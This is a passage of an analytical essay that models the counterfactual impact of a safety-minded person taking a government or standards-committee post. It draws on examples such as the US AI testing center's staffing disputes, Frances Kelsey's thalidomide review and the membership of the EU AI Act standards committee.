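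Neither man's employment history shows how much he worried about safety or what he would have done with an alarming test result. People join Anthropic for the research or the salary as well as out of concern, and a career official may worry a great deal about bioweapons. But if the Post's sources are right, a visible tie to a company known for its interest in safety can end an appointment, whatever the person believes.

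### When a hire loses the post early

The formula assumes that Ines would serve for the whole period. Let t be the share of the period she serves before someone removes her, and m′ the chance that her successor acts on safety motivation. On average over the period, the chance that the post-holder acts on safety motivation is t·r + (1 − t)·m′. If she never takes the job, the original replacement serves throughout, with a chance of m. Subtracting m gives an expression that takes the place of (r − m) in the decision term:

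t(r − m) + (1 − t)(m′ − m)

The successor may differ from the original replacement because the removal changes whom officials will consider. Suppose 40% of the suitable candidates have visible ties to AI safety, such as a past job, a research grant or a signature on a public letter. Suppose also that 60% of the candidates with ties would act on safety motivation, but only 10% of the others would. If officials ignore such ties, m is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. If the trouble over Ines makes them reject everyone with ties, m′ is 0.1.

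With r at 0.8 and t at 0.25, the new expression equals 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × (−0.2) = −0.025, which lowers the decision term in the original example from 0.75 to about −0.04. Ines does some good for three months, but her successor, who holds the job for the other nine, is less likely to care about safety than the person Ines displaced. If the successor is as competent as the original replacement, Ines's better ordinary work adds 0.05 before she leaves, so overall she makes almost no difference.

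The table shows the decision term for other values.

| Share of the period Ines serves (t) | m′ = 0.1 | m′ = 0.3 | m′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

When m′ is 0.1, the decision term is positive if she serves more than about 29% of the period. The last column covers the possibility that public criticism of the removal pushes officials to pick someone safety researchers respect.

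Ines can't know in advance whether anyone will remove her. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance of removal after three months, with m′ at 0.1, her expected decision term is two-thirds of 0.75 plus a third of −0.04, or about 0.49. A moderate risk of losing the post therefore removes about a third of the benefit, which is rarely enough to determine whether to take it.

The calculation also assumes that the original replacement would have stayed. Fall left after three months, and nobody has reported a similar dispute about his past employers. If Ines's replacement would also have left after a quarter of the period, and the same kind of successor would have followed, the last nine months would be the same either way and her decision term would be 0.19.

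Burns reportedly served four days, about 1% of a year. If the department would have picked Fall had Burns declined, m′ equals m, and the appointment made almost no difference to who ran the center. If the dispute led officials to choose Fall over someone they would otherwise have appointed, Burns's appointment could have made a difference in either direction.

Ines shouldn't hide her own ties, because officials would probably find out and she would have misled them. Before she resigns from her current job, she could ask the agency to disclose these ties to everyone who can block the appointment. She could also look for a less exposed post. Most of the federal procurement officers in the cost-overrun study kept their jobs when a new president took office, so t would be close to one in a post like theirs. Even with half as much say there (f = 0.15), she would add 0.38 over the full period,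 far more than a director who leaves after three months and is followed by an unconcerned successor.

### Who receives the findings

An official can keep her post and still lose influence if her findings go to different people. In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown a need to bring the center's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center.

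In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. According to the story, which ABC News carried, some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please technology companies. Others think the move could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

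Both views could be right. If fewer of Ines's findings affected anything because the public never saw them, f might fall from 0.3 to 0.1. Each decision that still depended on her would then have to matter three times as much to keep her decision term at 0.75. That could happen, since the center helps test frontier models before release, and a private warning to someone who can delay a release may achieve more than a public report. But the administration's safety pact with AI companies is voluntary, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

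Secrecy could also make an evaluator's motives matter more. If nobody outside the government can read the center's reports, the center loses the kind of check that METR gave Anthropic. That would make p_s − p_u larger even as f gets smaller.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In 1960, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had much firmer powers over new drugs than the center has over AI models. A company had to apply before it could sell a new drug, but it could begin sales if the agency raised no objection within 60 days. That September, the FDA gave Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the month before, an application for thalidomide. Doctors in West Germany and Britain were already prescribing this sedative, and her superiors expected an easy first case.

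Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was too thin and told the company, Richardson-Merrell, that its application was incomplete. When it sent more material, the 60 days started again. The company contacted her repeatedly and complained to her superiors. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage, and she then asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Late that year, doctors in West Germany and Australia connected the drug with severe birth defects. The company withdrew its application in March 1962. Worldwide, thalidomide caused malformations in about 10,000 children.

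Kelsey recognised that the company had not shown the drug to be safe, saw why nerve damage in adults might matter for a fetus, and kept objecting when people wanted her to stop. She hadn't predicted the birth defects, but she knew from her own research during the Second World War that rabbit embryos couldn't break down quinine the way adult rabbits could. Another reviewer could have cared just as much about patients without thinking to ask about pregnancy, so the case is better evidence for the value of judgment than of motivation.

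It also depended on persistence. About 14 months passed between the application and the discovery of the birth defects, which is long enough for seven 60-day deadlines. If a reviewer had to find a good reason to object at each deadline, someone with a 95% chance of objecting each time would have a 70% chance of objecting all seven times, compared with 21% for someone with an 80% chance each time. The formula adds up separate decisions, so it would miss how a small difference at each step can become a large difference in the result when a single lapse is enough to let a dangerous product through.

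More than 40 countries allowed thalidomide, but this is weak evidence of what a different reviewer would have done in Kelsey's place, because many of them had no agency that checked a drug's safety before sale. Britain set up its first such body only after the disaster. Canada is the closest comparison, because its officials did review new drugs and received an application from the same company at about the same time. They cleared thalidomide in November 1960, while East German experts turned it down. Since trained reviewers disagreed about the drug, another American reviewer might well have approved it.

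But this comparison is much weaker than one between judges who receive cases at random. Canadian officials worked under different rules and decided before the letter about nerve damage appeared. An American reviewer who had asked for more data just twice would have had information that the Canadians lacked. Kelsey's superiors also backed her, and they might have supported or overruled someone else. If another reviewer would have had an even chance of approving the drug, Kelsey's counterfactual impact is half the harm that approval would have caused. But we can't tell from a few foreign decisions whether the chance was 20% or 80%.

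Her power was also limited, because Richardson-Merrell had already given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it described as trials, and some American children were harmed. People remember Kelsey because the drug turned out to be dangerous. A reviewer who delayed a safe and useful drug by 14 months would be much less famous, so her case can't show how often such caution does more good than harm.

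### Who writes Europe's AI standards

Unlike Kelsey, no member of a standards committee can stop a product alone. The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and leaves many details to technical standards. The European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman that a company that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal automatically counts as complying with the corresponding part of the law. One clause in such a standard can therefore affect many companies.

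Influencing these standards doesn't necessarily affect catastrophic risk. The Commission's request to the committee concerns high-risk systems, and the AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. A good clause on cybersecurity or record-keeping might still make a catastrophe less likely, but a clause on bias in hiring software probably wouldn't, however valuable it is for other reasons. Ines should leave clauses like that out of N.

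CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, write the standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. Someone who wants to take part normally joins a national standards body, which may charge a fee, and asks for a place in its delegation. In *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, White and Larsson (2025) told an audience at Lund University in Sweden that any of the university's employees could get involved, and that academics should take part much more than they do. People who don't join learn little about the work because confidentiality rules cover every unfinished standard, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation.

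The committee doesn't publish a list of its members, and its secretariat didn't respond when Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked for one. The group instead looked for people who said online that they took part, and found 143 (*Bias baked in*, 2025). Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, or 55% together. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Consultants don't have to disclose publicly who pays them, so the share representing corporations could be from 38% to 55% of those identified.

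The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, including all 143, the share from corporations and consultancies would be between 39% and 68%, depending on how many of the other 57 came from either. The Commission agreed that industry had a majority but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that more civil society experts were taking part than in work on other safety rules, and that it funds some of them.

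Headcounts may understate the influence of large companies, because a company with branches in several countries can join several national bodies. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries all made similar points in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups. Corporate Europe Observatory has a strong view of corporate influence, but Hallensleben's remarks and the Commission's reply support its study's main point that industry has the largest presence.

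### Consensus, national votes and the first draft

Small working groups write the text. The experts in them represent themselves and their employers, not their countries, and they work by consensus. In standards work, consensus means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, so not everyone has to agree. Ines couldn't veto a weak clause, but she could hold it up if she had a good argument and other members took her side.

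The draft then goes to the national standards bodies for an enquiry, in which they comment and vote. They normally hold a second, formal vote on the final text, and larger countries' votes count for more. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exception to speed up the AI standards. If the enquiry is positive, CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version of the standard. A national body that notices a weak clause during the enquiry may therefore have to accept it until then, which gives whoever wrote the clause more influence.

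Drafters have a further advantage because a standard has to start from some text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company with an existing internal policy can submit it as a starting point and so shape the discussion for everyone else. Complying is also easier for the company if the standard ends up close to that policy. Like the subordinate's proposals in Jo's model, a drafter's wording often survives because nobody wants to spend another meeting changing it.

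The convenor, who leads a working group, decides what it discusses and when, proposes how to resolve comments, and judges whether the group has reached consensus. Ines would soon lose the other members' trust if she used this role to push through her own wording. But she could make sure the group discussed a difficult question, such as how to test for a rare failure, before time ran out.

The Commission limits how much a drafter can weaken the rules. When it replied to the Ombudsman, seven of its officials had registered to observe the committee. They can't vote and don't draft, but they explain what the law requires. The Commission also reviews each finished standard before citing it. In its response to Corporate Europe Observatory, it pointed out that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risks to health, safety and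 fundamental rights. If an indifferent drafter had copied the international definition, the Commission would probably have objected.

The European Commission's review is less useful where the law is vague. The AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until what remains is "acceptable", and reasonable people can disagree about what that means. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it can't interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. A drafter's motives matter most in clauses that interpret vague terms like this, where several wordings would pass the review but some would protect people better than others.

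Some of this work is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in support of the AI Act. It covers how a company manages the quality of its AI systems and applies from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Three other CEN-CENELEC drafts went to the national bodies in May: *AI Risk Management* (2026), on a subject close to Ines's concerns; *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity; and *prEN 18229-1*, on keeping logs of what a system does. Their planned publication dates are January and May 2027. If Ines joined now, she would probably have more influence over the next versions than over these.

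The committee might also become less important. Experts quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* want the Commission to write its own common specifications through a more open process, because the standards weren't going to be ready by an August deadline. If the Commission did so, L would fall for the committee's work on the same subjects.

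### A company delegate, a neutral engineer or an empty seat

An ordinary job has one holder, but a delegation can usually take another member, so Ines can join as an ordinary member without displacing a company delegate. If she doesn't, often nobody will join in her place. But a working group has only one convenor and usually one lead author for each draft, so if she turned down one of those roles, a company delegate or a neutral engineer might well take it.

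Suppose 20 clauses a year involve a conflict between safety and another goal, and one member's position determines the wording of two of them. With the earlier values, Ines would get the safer wording 60% of the time. A neutral engineer, who wants a clear standard but rarely thinks about catastrophe, would get it 40% of the time, and a company delegate with instructions to keep the requirements light would get it 20% of the time. If the seat were empty, the remaining members, many of them from industry, would choose the safer wording 30% of the time.

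A committee seat is part-time, so suppose the ordinary work is worth 0.5 a year at standard competence. Ines's competence is 1.1, the engineer's is 1.0, and the delegate's is 1.2 because colleagues at the company can help.

| Who would be there instead of Ines | Decision term | Output term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company delegate | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| Neutral engineer | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
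| Nobody | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.15 |

Ines adds the most when the seat would otherwise be empty, even though an empty seat would lead to better choices than a company delegate would make. Almost half of what she adds in that case comes from ordinary work, such as checking references and answering comments, that she assumes nobody else would do. If the other members would do all of that work without her, her total falls to 0.60, and she would add more by taking a seat that would otherwise go to the company delegate.

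That ranking depends on what the delegate would do, and Ines can't learn this from the employer's name any more than she could with Burns or Fall. A company with strict internal rules may want its competitors to follow them too. If its delegate would get the safer wording half the time, Ines's decision term against them would be 0.20, and the neutral engineer would be the worse replacement.

The differences are larger for a lead author. If Ines's choice prevailed in six clauses a year instead of two, her decision term would be 1.2 compared with the engineer and 2.4 compared with the company delegate told to keep the requirements light. New members rarely get such roles immediately, so she would probably have to start as an ordinary member. She could use that time to read the minutes of earlier meetings, which are available to members, and find out what the other likely candidates have argued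 for.
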